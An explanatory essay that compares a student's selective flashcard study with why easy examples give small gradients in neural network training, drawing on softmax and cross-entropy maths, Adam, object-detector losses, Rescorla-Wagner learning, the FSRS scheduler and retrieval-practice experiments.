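# Easy examples, small gradients and selective memorisation in machine learning

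## The analogy and the terms it needs

Selective memorisation means spending study time on what one does not yet know and skipping the rest. A student learning Korean vocabulary from flashcards does this without much thought. She puts the cards she answers at once aside until next week and spends most of her evening on the words she gets wrong.

Something similar happens when software trains a neural network, even though the software has no instruction to do this. Take an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. During training, it receives a photograph of a dog and already gives the answer "dog" a probability of 99%. The software processes this photograph in the same way as every other, but the classifier barely changes, because the size of the change depends on the size of the error. A photograph whose correct category gets a probability of 2%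 changes the classifier much more.

The student saves the time she would have spent on a card she already knows, but training the classifier takes as much computing for the dog it already recognises as for the photograph it gets wrong. Many researchers have therefore proposed making the software deliberately imitate the student by training more often on hard examples, deleting easy ones from the dataset, skipping the predictable words in a text, or dropping practice problems that a model always solves. These proposals all rest on the same reasoning, and judging it requires some vocabulary.

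### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has many billions. Training adjusts the parameters using examples, each pairing an input (such as a photograph) with a correct answer, called the label ("dog").

For each input, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the prediction is. Classifiers and language models nearly always use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01, 50% gives about 0.69, and 2% gives about 3.9.

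An easy example is a training example whose correct answer the current model predicts with high probability. A hard example is one whose correct answer the model predicts with low probability. It may be rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, or the model may not have learned that kind of example yet. Whether an example is easy depends on the model and the stage of training. An untrained classifier guesses, so hardly any examples are easy at the start.

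To improve the model, the software needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Training moves every parameter the opposite way:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small multiplier on the gradient that the people running the training choose. With a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter at 2.00 with a gradient of 0.5 moves to 1.95. If its gradient is 0.005, it moves to 1.9995.

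Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as many cycles of two passes. In the forward pass, the system makes predictions and computes the loss. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, it works back from the loss through the network's layers and adjusts the parameters.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would take too long, so the software averages the gradients of a small group of examples, called a batch, and takes one step. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because the examples in each batch are chosen at random. Strictly, the name applies only to batches of a single example, and Google uses "mini-batch" for the usual sizes of 10 to 1,000, but most researchers say "stochastic gradient descent" for both.

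A batch of fifty examples therefore gives the parameters fifty separate pushes. Each push is a per-example gradient, the gradient of the loss on one example. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) equates it with the update the example would contribute when a language model trains on it. The gradient's length, or norm, measures how hard the example pushes. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a gradient with the two entries 3 and 4 has length 5.

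An example's training signal is the change it makes to the parameters. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way to choose data for teaching a language model to follow instructions, uses the gradient norm to measure the strength of that signal. This measure is exact only for the plain rule above. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size before taking the step, so a small gradient need not produce a proportionally small step.

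### One pass or two hundred

An epoch is one complete pass through the training set. Google's example uses a training set of 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50, so one epoch takes 20 steps.

Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, processing each image once per epoch. In *CAPSkip*, Choi (2026) tested a way of leaving easy images out of the backward pass, with training runs of 103 or 200 epochs on a standard dataset of small images in 100 categories. An image that is hard in the third epoch may be easy by the thirtieth, and it may become hard again when updates from other images disturb what the network had learned. Researchers call a change from correct to incorrect classification a forgetting event. The student's situation is similar, because she also meets the same card repeatedly and can record how she did each time.

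Language models have mostly learned differently. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout an enormous body of text. The text needs no separate labels, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. A run usually goes through the text once or slightly more. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) uses the phrase "near-one-epoch training" for Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use to study memorisation.

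In a single pass, no card comes up twice. If a token is easy, the model must have learned the pattern from other text, or the same passage must appear elsewhere in the corpus. Such repetition is common enough to matter. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites studies in which 3 to 14% of the tokens in web collections appear in near-identical form in several documents. A single pass also rules out some methods developed for image classifiers, which store each example's loss from earlier epochs and use it to decide what to skip in the next. Selection has to use the current prediction or another model's evaluation instead.

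However, training in a single pass is becoming less typical. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers of the most advanced models have used up the high-quality public text and must repeat data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same problem and notes that researchers developed many older techniques largely for single-epoch training. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong's main grid of experiments used runs of one to sixteen epochs. A language model may thus train on a passage a few times, while an image classifier trains on a picture a hundred times or more, so evidence about skipping easy examples in one setting does not automatically carry over to the other.

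### Two senses of "memorise"

For the student, memorising selectively means choosing what to study. In machine learning, "memorisation" usually means that a network has stored the details of an individual training example. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) contrasts this with learning the patterns that many examples share.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines memorisation by comparing a model trained on the full dataset with one trained on the same data minus one example. If the first model predicts that example's label and the second probably does not, the training procedure has memorised the label. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) uses this definition as a score, the difference between the chances of a correct answer with and without the example in the training data. For example, if networks trained on a certain photograph classify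 it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.85. Measuring the score takes a lot of computation, because each example requires new training runs without it.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects further definitions from work on language models. A model has discoverably memorised a passage if it reproduces the rest exactly when given the opening. Counterfactual memorisation, the analogue of the classifier test, is measured by comparing models that trained on the text with models that did not.

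The dog photograph at 99% shows why the two senses must be kept separate. The classifier may have learned what dogs look like from thousands of other photographs, so that it would have recognised this one without training on it. Its memorisation score is then close to zero. Or the photograph may show an odd breed in bad light, and only repeated training on that picture raised the probability to 99%. In both cases it is now an easy example with a small loss. If the software had removed the picture from the start, the classifier would still recognise the ordinary dog but would probably get the odd one wrong.

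The 2019 work also argues that a network may need to memorise rare and atypical cases to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data, because real datasets contain a long tail of them. On that view, a student's neglect of "known" cards is connected to a network's storage of individual examples, since some examples are easy only after repeated training on them.

### The argument and its three claims

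Arguments for skipping easy examples go back more than thirty years. In 1991 Munro, in *Repeat Until Bored*, proposed a rule that keeps presenting the same example to a network until its error falls below a set level, then draws another at random. Munro took the idea from watching small children, who repeat a task several times and then abruptly stop. *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (2015) proposed that batches should favour the most relevant examples instead of using every example equally often.

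The flashcard comparison appears in *Repeat before Forgetting* (Amiri, Miller and Savova, 2017), which applied a version of the Leitner system to training examples. In the Leitner system, flashcards move between boxes with different review intervals. In the paper's version, every example starts in a queue that the network trains on at each epoch. A correct classification moves it to a queue used every second epoch, the next moves it to one used every fourth, and so on. Any mistake sends it back to the first queue. Amiri and colleagues also designed a more flexible scheduler modelled on human forgetting.

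Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) make the argument most bluntly in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*. They write that training spends most of its computation on examples that are "properly handled, and could be ignored". In their account, many examples reach that state after a few epochs, and most of these could then be dropped without affecting the final model. They present this as something any practitioner notices. Their method, however, does not permanently ignore any example. It uses importance sampling, which draws some examples more often than others and reweights them so that the average update stays the same.

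Similar thinking is now common in work on language models. Wu's survey lists "insufficiently challenging" data among the defects of fine-tuning sets, the smaller datasets developers use to train a model further after pretraining. It adds that some examples are unnecessary even after duplicates are removed.

These authors differ in what they would do with an easy example. Munro's rule moves on from it, Amiri and colleagues postpone it, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret draw it less often. All of them, though, rely on some or all of the following steps, and each step could fail while the others hold:

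1. Low error gives a small update.
2. A small update means little contribution to learning.
3. Training effort should therefore go elsewhere.

The claim that low error gives a small update concerns one example at one moment, and calculus can settle most of it. "Low error" has to mean low loss here, because a correct answer can still have a high loss. A classifier with 100 categories can rank the right one first while giving it a probability of only 30%, which makes the loss about 1.2, far above the 0.01 of the dog photograph. Choi's method allows for this by taking only the images that the model classifies correctly, sorting them by the length of their gradients in the network's last layer, and skipping those with the shortest gradients first.

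Small updates can add up over a whole training run, so a small update at one step does not imply a small contribution. A thousand examples that each push a parameter by 0.001 in the same direction move it as far as one example that pushes it by 1. If half of them push the other way, the parameter ends up where it started. Choi points out that the effect of skipping examples on the update depends on the sum of the skipped gradients, which a score for each example on its own cannot capture. An example can also contribute to learning without moving the parameters to a new position. The student who never looks at her known cards again will forget some of them, and an easy example might likewise help the network retain something it has already learned.

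The advice to spend effort elsewhere depends not only on the two claims before it but also on how much computation it saves and where that computation goes instead. Finding out whether an example is easy for the current model normally takes a forward pass. Katharopoulos and Fleuret, like Choi, assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Under that assumption, running every example forward and only half of them backward saves a third of the time, and skipping every backward pass would save only two thirds. The effort also has to go somewhere better, and the hard examples that would receive it include mislabelled ones, on which extra training teaches the wrong answer. Finally, biased selection, which favours some examples without reweighting them, changes what the training optimises. The model then minimises its average loss over a mixture in which hard examples count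 for more than they do in the original data.

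## Why a well-predicted example gives a small gradient

When a classifier already gives a photograph of a dog a 99% probability of being "dog", the software still computes a loss and a gradient for it, but both are tiny.

### The error at the logits

Suppose the classifier has three categories, and its logits for dog, wolf and fox are a, b and c. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probability of "dog" is

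p = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

The loss is −ln p. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, which gives

loss = −a + ln(e^a + e^b + e^c)

The gradient on the logits gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. Raising a lowers the first term at a rate of 1 and raises the second term at a rate of e^a divided by the total, which is p. The net rate is p − 1. Raising b or c raises only the second term, at a rate equal to the probability of "wolf" or "fox" respectively.

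The same pattern holds for any number of answers. The gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the first of three categories, "dog", is correct and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.007 and 0.003, the gradient is (−0.01, 0.007, 0.003). If it gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the gradient is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "dog" and lowers the other two.

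The length of this list of errors depends almost entirely on p, the probability of the correct answer. The error on the correct logit has size 1 − p. The errors on the wrong logits are positive and also add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The length is therefore at least 1 − p and at most √2 × (1 − p), where √2 is about 1.41.

| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Error on the correct logit | Longest possible logit gradient |
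|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 | 1.273 |

The loss and the error are nearly equal for well-predicted examples, but the loss is much larger for badly predicted ones, because it has no upper limit while the error cannot exceed 1. When the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss triples to 6.9, but the error rises only 11%, to 0.999.

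An example with a higher loss can even have a shorter gradient. For example, a classifier with 100 categories might give the correct answer for one photograph a probability of 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.9 evenly over the 99 wrong answers. The loss is 2.30 and the logit gradient has length 0.90. For a second photograph, it might give the correct answer 0.3 and put the remaining 0.7 on a single wrong answer. The loss is then 1.20, but the logit gradient has length 0.99. Selecting examples by loss would favour the first photograph, although the second has the longer logit gradient.

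### Squared error and the hinge loss

The gradient also shrinks with other losses as the prediction improves. A network that predicts a number, such as a house price, usually trains on the squared error, whose gradient is twice the difference between the prediction and the true value. Katharopoulos and Fleuret point out that the gradient goes to zero whenever the loss does, both for squared error and for the two-category version of cross-entropy. They add that a large loss is a poor guide to the size of the gradient.

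Squared error behaves worse when the network's output is a probability. In a two-category classifier that gives the correct answer probability p, the gradient is multiplied by the slope of p with respect to the logit, which is p × (1 − p). At p = 0.5 the gradient on the logit has size 0.25. At p = 0.01, when the classifier is 99% sure of the wrong answer, it is only 0.02, so the network would barely learn from its worst mistakes. Cross-entropy avoids this because the slope of the logarithm, 1/p, cancels the p that makes the product vanish.

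The hinge loss, used in support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), can produce gradients of exactly zero. If s is the score in favour of the correct category, the loss is 1 − s when s is below 1 and zero otherwise. An example with a score of 0.9 therefore gives a full-size gradient, and one with a score of 1.1 gives none. The perceptron, an even older method, has a similar on-off rule and updates only on mistakes. Under cross-entropy, an easy example's gradient in theory never reaches exactly zero.

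### From the logits to the parameters

The logits depend on the parameters, and the chain rule of calculus connects the two:

gradient on the parameters = sum over all answers of (error on that answer's logit × sensitivity of that logit to the parameters)

The Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each logit is to each parameter. It depends on the input and the current parameters, but not on the label. A small error ensures a small gradient only if the Jacobian is not unusually large.

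The last layer multiplies h, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input, by its weights to produce the logits. The length of the gradient on those weights is the length of the error times the length of h. Suppose one photograph has an error of length 0.014 (p = 0.99 with two categories) and an h of length 100, and another has an error of length 0.14 (p = 0.9) and an h of length 5. Their gradients have lengths 1.4 and 0.7, so the better-predicted photograph gives a gradient twice as long.

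How often this happens depends on how much the Jacobian varies between examples. Katharopoulos and Fleuret argue that it varies little, because the usual ways of setting a network's initial parameters and normalising its internal values keep lists such as h similar in size. They tested this on an image classifier at intervals during training, using 16,384 sampled points. They compared the true length of the gradient with two substitutes that are quicker to compute, the last layer's error and the loss, after converting each measure to a sampling probability. The substitute based on the last layer's error matched almost perfectly, with a total squared discrepancy of 0.002. The loss had a discrepancy of 0.017 and followed the true length only where gradients were very small. The loss therefore identifies easy examples reliably but ranks hard ones poorly.

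Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) argue in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* that the length of the error approximates the length of the whole gradient if the sensitivities of the different logits are roughly orthogonal and have similar sizes across logits and examples. In their image classifiers, this approximation became accurate after a few epochs. In an untrained network, a score based on full gradients identified useful training examples better than chance, while a score based on errors alone did so inconsistently.

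Language models have a more severe version of the problem. They have tens of thousands of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, while h has at most a few thousand entries, so much of the error is lost when it passes back through the output layer. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much is lost in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on 10,000 web documents. Between 95% and 99% of the length of the logit gradient lay in directions that the output layer cannot pass back. The cosine of the angle between the original gradient and the part that survived was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two tokens with errors of equal size can therefore change the earlier layers by quite different amounts, depending on how much of each error gets through.

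### After every example is right

A classifier that gets every training example right still has a small positive loss on each, so training continues. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved what training converges to in the simplest case, a linear classifier on linearly separable data. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sign of the total to choose between two categories. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly.

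Once the weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them all changes no classification but doubles every score, which lowers the loss. No finite weights are therefore optimal, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges, however, and it determines the boundary between the categories. Soudry and colleagues' theorem shows that this boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest possible distance to the nearest training examples. A support vector machine is trained explicitly to find the maximum-margin boundary.

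A well-predicted example gives a small gradient because of the exponential in the loss: an example whose score in favour of the correct category is s contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^−s. Examples with scores of 5 and 10 have weights of 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the first, which is nearer the boundary, contributes about 150 times as much if the inputs are of similar size. When the classifier's weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Both contributions shrink, but those from distant examples shrink so much faster that the gradient eventually comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary. Plain gradient descent thus ends up concentrating on the hardest of the examples it has already learned, without anyone selecting them.

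The weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance.

The theorem covers linear classifiers with cross-entropy or a similar loss, and an extension covers more than two categories. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues proved it only for training a single layer under restrictive conditions. They also trained an ordinary image classifier for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. By epoch 400 it misclassified 0.07% of the training images and 9.1% of the validation images, which it had not trained on. Over the remaining 3,600 epochs, the tiny gradients reduced the training loss from 0.002 to 0.00003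 but the validation error only to 8.9%.

A much larger effect appears in small networks that learn arithmetic. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks can reach perfect accuracy on the training sums long before they do well on new ones. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Without extra measures to keep the weights small, accuracy on new sums often stopped improving early or never improved.

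Prieto and colleagues traced this to rounding. When the correct logit is far above the others, the computer adds a tiny number to a huge one and gets the huge one back. The loss and the gradient on the correct logit then become exactly zero. Computing the softmax in higher precision postponed the problem and let the networks improve further. When the researchers set the correct logit's gradient to zero themselves, learning stopped in much the same way. So the networks needed the small gradients from sums they already had right in order to get new sums right. But most of each late update only scaled up the logits without changing any answer, and removing that part made the networks generalise sooner.

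The probability at which the correct logit's gradient becomes zero depends on the number format. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic this happens once the model's probability for the correct answer is within about 6 parts in 100 million of 1. If the software computes the loss in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, it happens at a probability of about 99.6%. The gradients on the wrong logits remain nonzero, so the example still contributes some gradient.

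### Adam and the size of the step

Adam does not shrink its steps in proportion to the gradient. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant, ε, usually 0.00000001. If the gradient stays at a value g, the step before multiplying by the learning rate is g / (|g| + ε). A gradient of 0.5 gives a step of 1.000, and a gradient of 0.000005 gives 0.998.

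Adam does its division after the software has averaged the gradients over the batch, so an easy example that pushes a parameter by 0.01 alongside a hard one that pushes it by 0.9 still supplies about 1% of the total. An example with low error therefore contributes a small share of the update under Adam, as it does under the plain rule. But once the whole batch is easy, the update itself is not small, because Adam scales the tiny average back up to nearly full size. According to Barron and colleagues, this continues until the model assigns the wrong answers a combined probability of roughly one in 100 million.

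Combined with the rounding problem, this scaling can produce a large jump. While every example is past the threshold, the gradients nearly vanish and Adam's running average of their squares decays towards zero. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their gradients reappear, and Adam divides them by a number that is now far too small. On one arithmetic task, Barron and colleagues saw a single such jump cut accuracy on new sums from 61% to 23%. With a corrected softmax, the same network reached 85%. On another task, where training also shrank the weights a little at every step, the damage was mild, with a final accuracy of 94% against 100%.

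Adam also changes which boundary the classifier approaches. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that on linearly separable data Adam maximises a margin measured relative to the largest single weight, whereas gradient descent's margin is measured relative to the length of the whole weight vector. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam favours its own boundary first and approaches gradient descent's later, once the gradients are small compared with ε. For most of the learning-rate schedules it studies, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows with a power of ln(1/ε), but getting close to gradient descent's boundary takes a number that grows with a power of 1/ε. At the usual setting of ε, ln(1/ε) is about 18 and 1/ε is 100 million. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam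 on Separable Data* (2025) shows that batch size also matters, since Adam with one example per step reached gradient descent's boundary on one class of datasets where full-batch Adam did not. Which correctly classified examples shape the boundary therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

### Many small gradients

A short gradient guarantees that one example has a small effect in one step. Paul and colleagues prove that removing an example from a batch changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. This guarantee doesn't cover removing many examples together, and their small errors can add up. A thousand examples at p = 0.99 have a total error of 10, while ten examples at p = 0.1 have a total error of 9.

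Object detectors find and label objects in a picture. One common type evaluates between 10,000 and 100,000 candidate boxes per image, only a few of which contain an object. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, found that the easily recognised background boxes together made up most of the loss and dominated the gradient, so they designed a loss that gives easy examples less weight.

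Small gradients from many easy examples can outweigh large gradients from a few hard ones. Detectors usually add a constant, the bias, to the "object" logit of every box, so the gradient on the bias is the sum of the errors (predicted probability minus label). Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 background boxes a 1% probability of containing an object, and each of ten real objects a 10% probability. The background boxes contribute 10 to the gradient and the objects contribute −9, so gradient descent lowers the bias and the detector becomes less likely to report the ten objects it was already missing. Lin and colleagues give a typical ratio of one object box per 1,000 background boxes, which is ten times the imbalance in this example.

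In *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, Li, Liu and Wang (2018) grouped a trained detector's boxes by size of error and counted them. The very easy boxes outnumbered all others by orders of magnitude. The very hard ones also outnumbered those of medium difficulty, and Li and colleagues regard most of the very hard ones as outliers that the detector could learn only by getting other boxes wrong. Their objection to easy examples applies only to deciding whether a box contains an object. When the detector adjusts a box's position, even a nearly correct box has some error left, and reducing it directly improves the result.

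The totals of 10 and 9 assume that all the gradients point the same way, as they do for the bias. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their sum would grow only with the square root of their number. The thousand easy examples would then give a combined gradient of length about 0.3, and the ten hard ones about 2.8. Real networks fall somewhere between these cases, so the number of easy examples and the size of their errors are not enough to determine how much they contribute together.

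The gradients of hard examples can also cancel one another, as Paul and colleagues note. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) analyses this for the output layer of a language model by splitting each vocabulary token's gradient into two parts, one from the gap between the token's predicted and actual probability and the other from the randomness of which token appears. Early in training, more frequent tokens also tend to have larger gradients.

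Suppose two words follow a certain phrase equally often and the model correctly gives each of them 50%. Every occurrence has a loss of 0.69 and an error of 0.5, but half of the occurrences push the first word's logit up and half push it down, so over many occurrences the pushes cancel. Now suppose only one word ever follows another phrase and the model gives it 99%. Each occurrence has a loss of only 0.01, but they all push that word's logit up, and after 1,000 occurrences the pushes add up to as much as 10.

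## How surprise and difficulty affect human memory

Psychologists and engineers arrived separately at almost the same learning rule. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of conditioning, the process by which an animal comes to expect food or a shock after a signal such as a light. On each trial, the model changes the strength V with which a signal predicts the outcome:

change in V = α × β × (λ − V_total)

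Here λ is the outcome that occurred, say 1 for a shock and 0 for none. V_total is the animal's prediction, the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, stand for how noticeable the signal and the outcome are.

Engineers have the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. It trains a linear unit, a network whose single output is the weighted sum of its inputs:

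change in w = learning rate × (target − output) × x

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent on half the squared error, whose gradient on each weight is −(target − output) × x. If x is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, the two equations are identical, with the weights as Rescorla and Wagner's strengths, the target as λ, the output as V_total and the learning rate as α × β. Under cross-entropy, the error at the logits is also the outcome minus the prediction.

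Suppose α × β is 0.3 and a noise always precedes a shock. The associative strength of the noise rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, and reaches 0.97 after ten trials. If the experimenter then adds a light to the noise, the light gains only about 0.008 on its first trial, because the noise already predicts the shock and the shock is now an easy example for the animal. In an untrained animal, the light would gain 0.3 on its first trial with the noise. Leon Kamin had seen this effect, called blocking, in rats in the late 1960s, and Rescorla and Wagner built their model partly to explain it.

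### Surprise and the memory of single events

*Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* (Rouhani and Niv, 2021) tested how well this rule fits people's behaviour and whether surprise also helps them remember particular events. On each trial, participants saw a picture representing a category with some average reward and estimated that average in cents. They then saw the actual payment beside a second picture. Every picture appeared only once, so the researchers could later test memory for each one.

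The researchers calculated each trial's learning rate by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the error that preceded it. The rate is constant in the simplest Rescorla-Wagner model, but in both experiments it rose with the size of the error. Big surprises therefore changed people's estimates disproportionately, and well-predicted payments changed them even less than a constant rate would imply. The best-fitting models also included a learning rate that declined over time.

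Memory for the pictures also improved modestly with surprise. In the first experiment, payments varied widely in some stretches and little in others. Pictures shown with the payment scored 5.79 on an 8-point memory scale in the variable stretches and 5.54 in the steady ones. Pictures shown before the payment, when nothing surprising had happened yet, showed no reliable difference between the two.

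Researchers disagreed about whether signed or unsigned prediction errors matter for memory. The signed error is the outcome minus the prediction, and the unsigned error is the size of that difference. Someone who expects 50 cents and gets 90 has a signed error of +40, and someone who gets 10 has −40, but the unsigned error is 40 in both cases. If memory follows the signed error, the first person should remember the event better than usual and the second worse. If it follows the unsigned error, both should remember it better. *Multiple routes to enhanced memory for emotionally relevant events* (Rouhani, Niv and colleagues, 2023) connects the signed error with dopamine, which the midbrain releases when rewards beat expectations, and the unsigned error with norepinephrine, which another part of the brain releases after any surprise.

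Rouhani and Niv's second experiment suggests that signed and unsigned reward prediction errors both affect memory, but at different moments. It used two categories of pictures with different average rewards, so the first picture indicated whether to expect a high or low reward. Memory for that picture increased with the signed error, while memory for the picture shown with the payment increased with the unsigned error. Only the unsigned effect resembles gradient descent, where the sign of an error sets the direction of the update and the size of the error sets the size of the update. A linear unit trained on squared error makes an equally large update whether a payment is 40 cents above or below its prediction.

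Surprise need not involve rewards. In *Images with harder-to-reconstruct visual representations leave stronger memory traces* (2024), Qi Lin, Zifan Li and colleagues used a model that compresses photographs and tries to rebuild their features from the compressed version. People were later better at recognising the photographs that the model rebuilt badly than those it rebuilt well. The result shows that unusual pictures are memorable, but it is only indirect evidence that the brain computes such an error, because the error was measured in a computer model.

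### Spaced repetition and the gain from a review

In these experiments, people saw each event once. The flashcard student sees the same card many times, and the software that schedules her reviews contains an explicit formula for the value of each review. Jarrett Ye, an engineer at the vocabulary-app company MaiMemo, developed FSRS, a scheduler included in the widely used flashcard program Anki.

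FSRS describes each card with three numbers, which Anki defines in its documentation. Retrievability, R, is the probability that the student can recall the card now. Stability, S, is the number of days it takes for R to fall from 100% to 90%. Difficulty, D, runs from 1 to 10 and measures how hard it is to increase the stability. A technical guide titled *FSRS* gives the formula that version 6 applies after a successful recall:

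new S = S × (1 + e^w8 × (11 − D) × S^(−w9) × (e^(w10 × (1 − R)) − 1))

This formula applies when the student answers "Good". Another multiplier applies if the student presses "Hard" or "Easy". The default constants are w8 = 1.8722, w9 = 0.1666 and w10 = 0.796. The last bracket is the effect of retrievability, R, and is zero when R is 1.

The table applies the formula to a card of difficulty 5 with a stability of 100 days. The second column shows when the card reaches each level of retrievability, calculated from the FSRS forgetting curve.

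| Retrievability at review | Days since last review | e^(0.796 × (1 − R)) − 1 | New stability if recalled | Cross-entropy error, 1 − p, at the same probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | 0.0080 | 114 days | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.0829 | 250 days | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 929 | 0.2697 | 589 days | 0.3 |

The third column is about 0.8 times the last. A recall at 70% adds about 34 times as much as a recall at 99%, and a network's error on the correct logit is 30 times as large at 70% as at 99%. In this respect, the scheduler and the gradient discount easy items by almost the same factor.

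The student and the network differ when the answer is wrong. The formula above applies only if the student recalls the card, and at R = 0.7 she fails three times in ten. After a failure, a second formula cuts this card's stability from 100 days to about 5. A network that gives the correct answer a low probability gets a large update towards it. Developers of flashcard programs disagree about how much a failure should reduce stability. The *FSRS* guide reports that data from SuperMemo, an older program, support resetting stability almost to zero, while the FSRS data support keeping part of it.

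FSRS is a curve fitted to review records, which limits what can be proved about memory from its formula. Expertium's *A technical explanation of FSRS* describes fitting it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, as for a classifier. For one deck, the predicted stability was off by an average of 33% across levels of difficulty.

Better predictions of recall don't guarantee better learning. MaiMemo gave about 4,400 new users a variant of FSRS-6 and about 4,600 a variant of the older FSRS-3. The FSRS-6 variant predicted recall more accurately on past data but did not make learning more efficient. After 30 days, the share of users still completing their daily tasks was about 10% lower in relative terms in the FSRS-6 group than in the FSRS-3 group, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11).

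### Dropping known cards

By the formula, reviewing a card at 99% retrievability achieves very little, which seems to justify putting it aside. *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2008) tested this. In the experiment, 40 students in four groups learned 40 pairs of Swahili and English words over four study periods alternating with four test periods. Students saw both words in study periods and only the Swahili word in test periods. The groups differed in what happened to a pair after a student had recalled it once.

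| Where a pair stayed after its first correct recall | Average number of trials | Recall one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Study and test periods | 320 | about 80% |
| Test periods only | 237 | about 80% |
| Study periods only | 243 | 36% |
| Neither | 155 | 33% |

By the end of the session, nearly all students in every group had recalled every word at least once, and all groups expected to remember about half of them. A week later, every student who had continued to be tested on known words remembered more than every student who had stopped. Showing students a known pair again made no measurable difference, but asking them to recall it more than doubled how much they remembered.

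The group that dropped known words entirely used the fewest trials overall, but it used about 12 trials for each word it still knew after a week, compared with about 7 in the group that dropped known words only from the study periods. The dropped words had seemed easy only because the student had seen them a few minutes earlier. In FSRS terms, a correct answer is evidence of high retrievability at that moment, but much weaker evidence of stability.

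The finding that further study was useless has held up less well than the one about testing. Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork (2016), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, noticed that the groups also differed in how far apart their study periods were. Students who dropped known words from tests had shorter tests as they went on, so they saw each pair again sooner, and people generally learn less from repetitions close together. The researchers found the original pattern in a direct replication with 64 students. They then gave 36 students a mixture of words from all four study and test conditions, which made the gaps equal. These students remembered words that stayed only in the study periods clearly better than words they dropped altogether, and about as well as words that stayed only in the tests.

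The main reason to drop a card is to have more time for the others, but neither experiment gave students that extra time. In *Optimizing self-regulated study*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) fixed the total study time, so dropping a card left more time for the rest. In their first experiment, 60 students studied two lists of 20 Swahili words for ten minutes each, and could drop cards from only one of the lists. They remembered less from that list, both immediately and a week later. Some students had dropped every card and then sat in front of a blank screen. Among the other students, recall was 33% for the list with dropping and 36% for the list without, a difference that could be due to chance.

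In the second experiment, students who said they dropped easy or known words recalled 62% from both lists. Those who dropped hard words, or a mixture, recalled 52% from the list with dropping and 70% from the list without it. So dropping known words neither helped nor harmed recall on average, even though it freed time for the rest.

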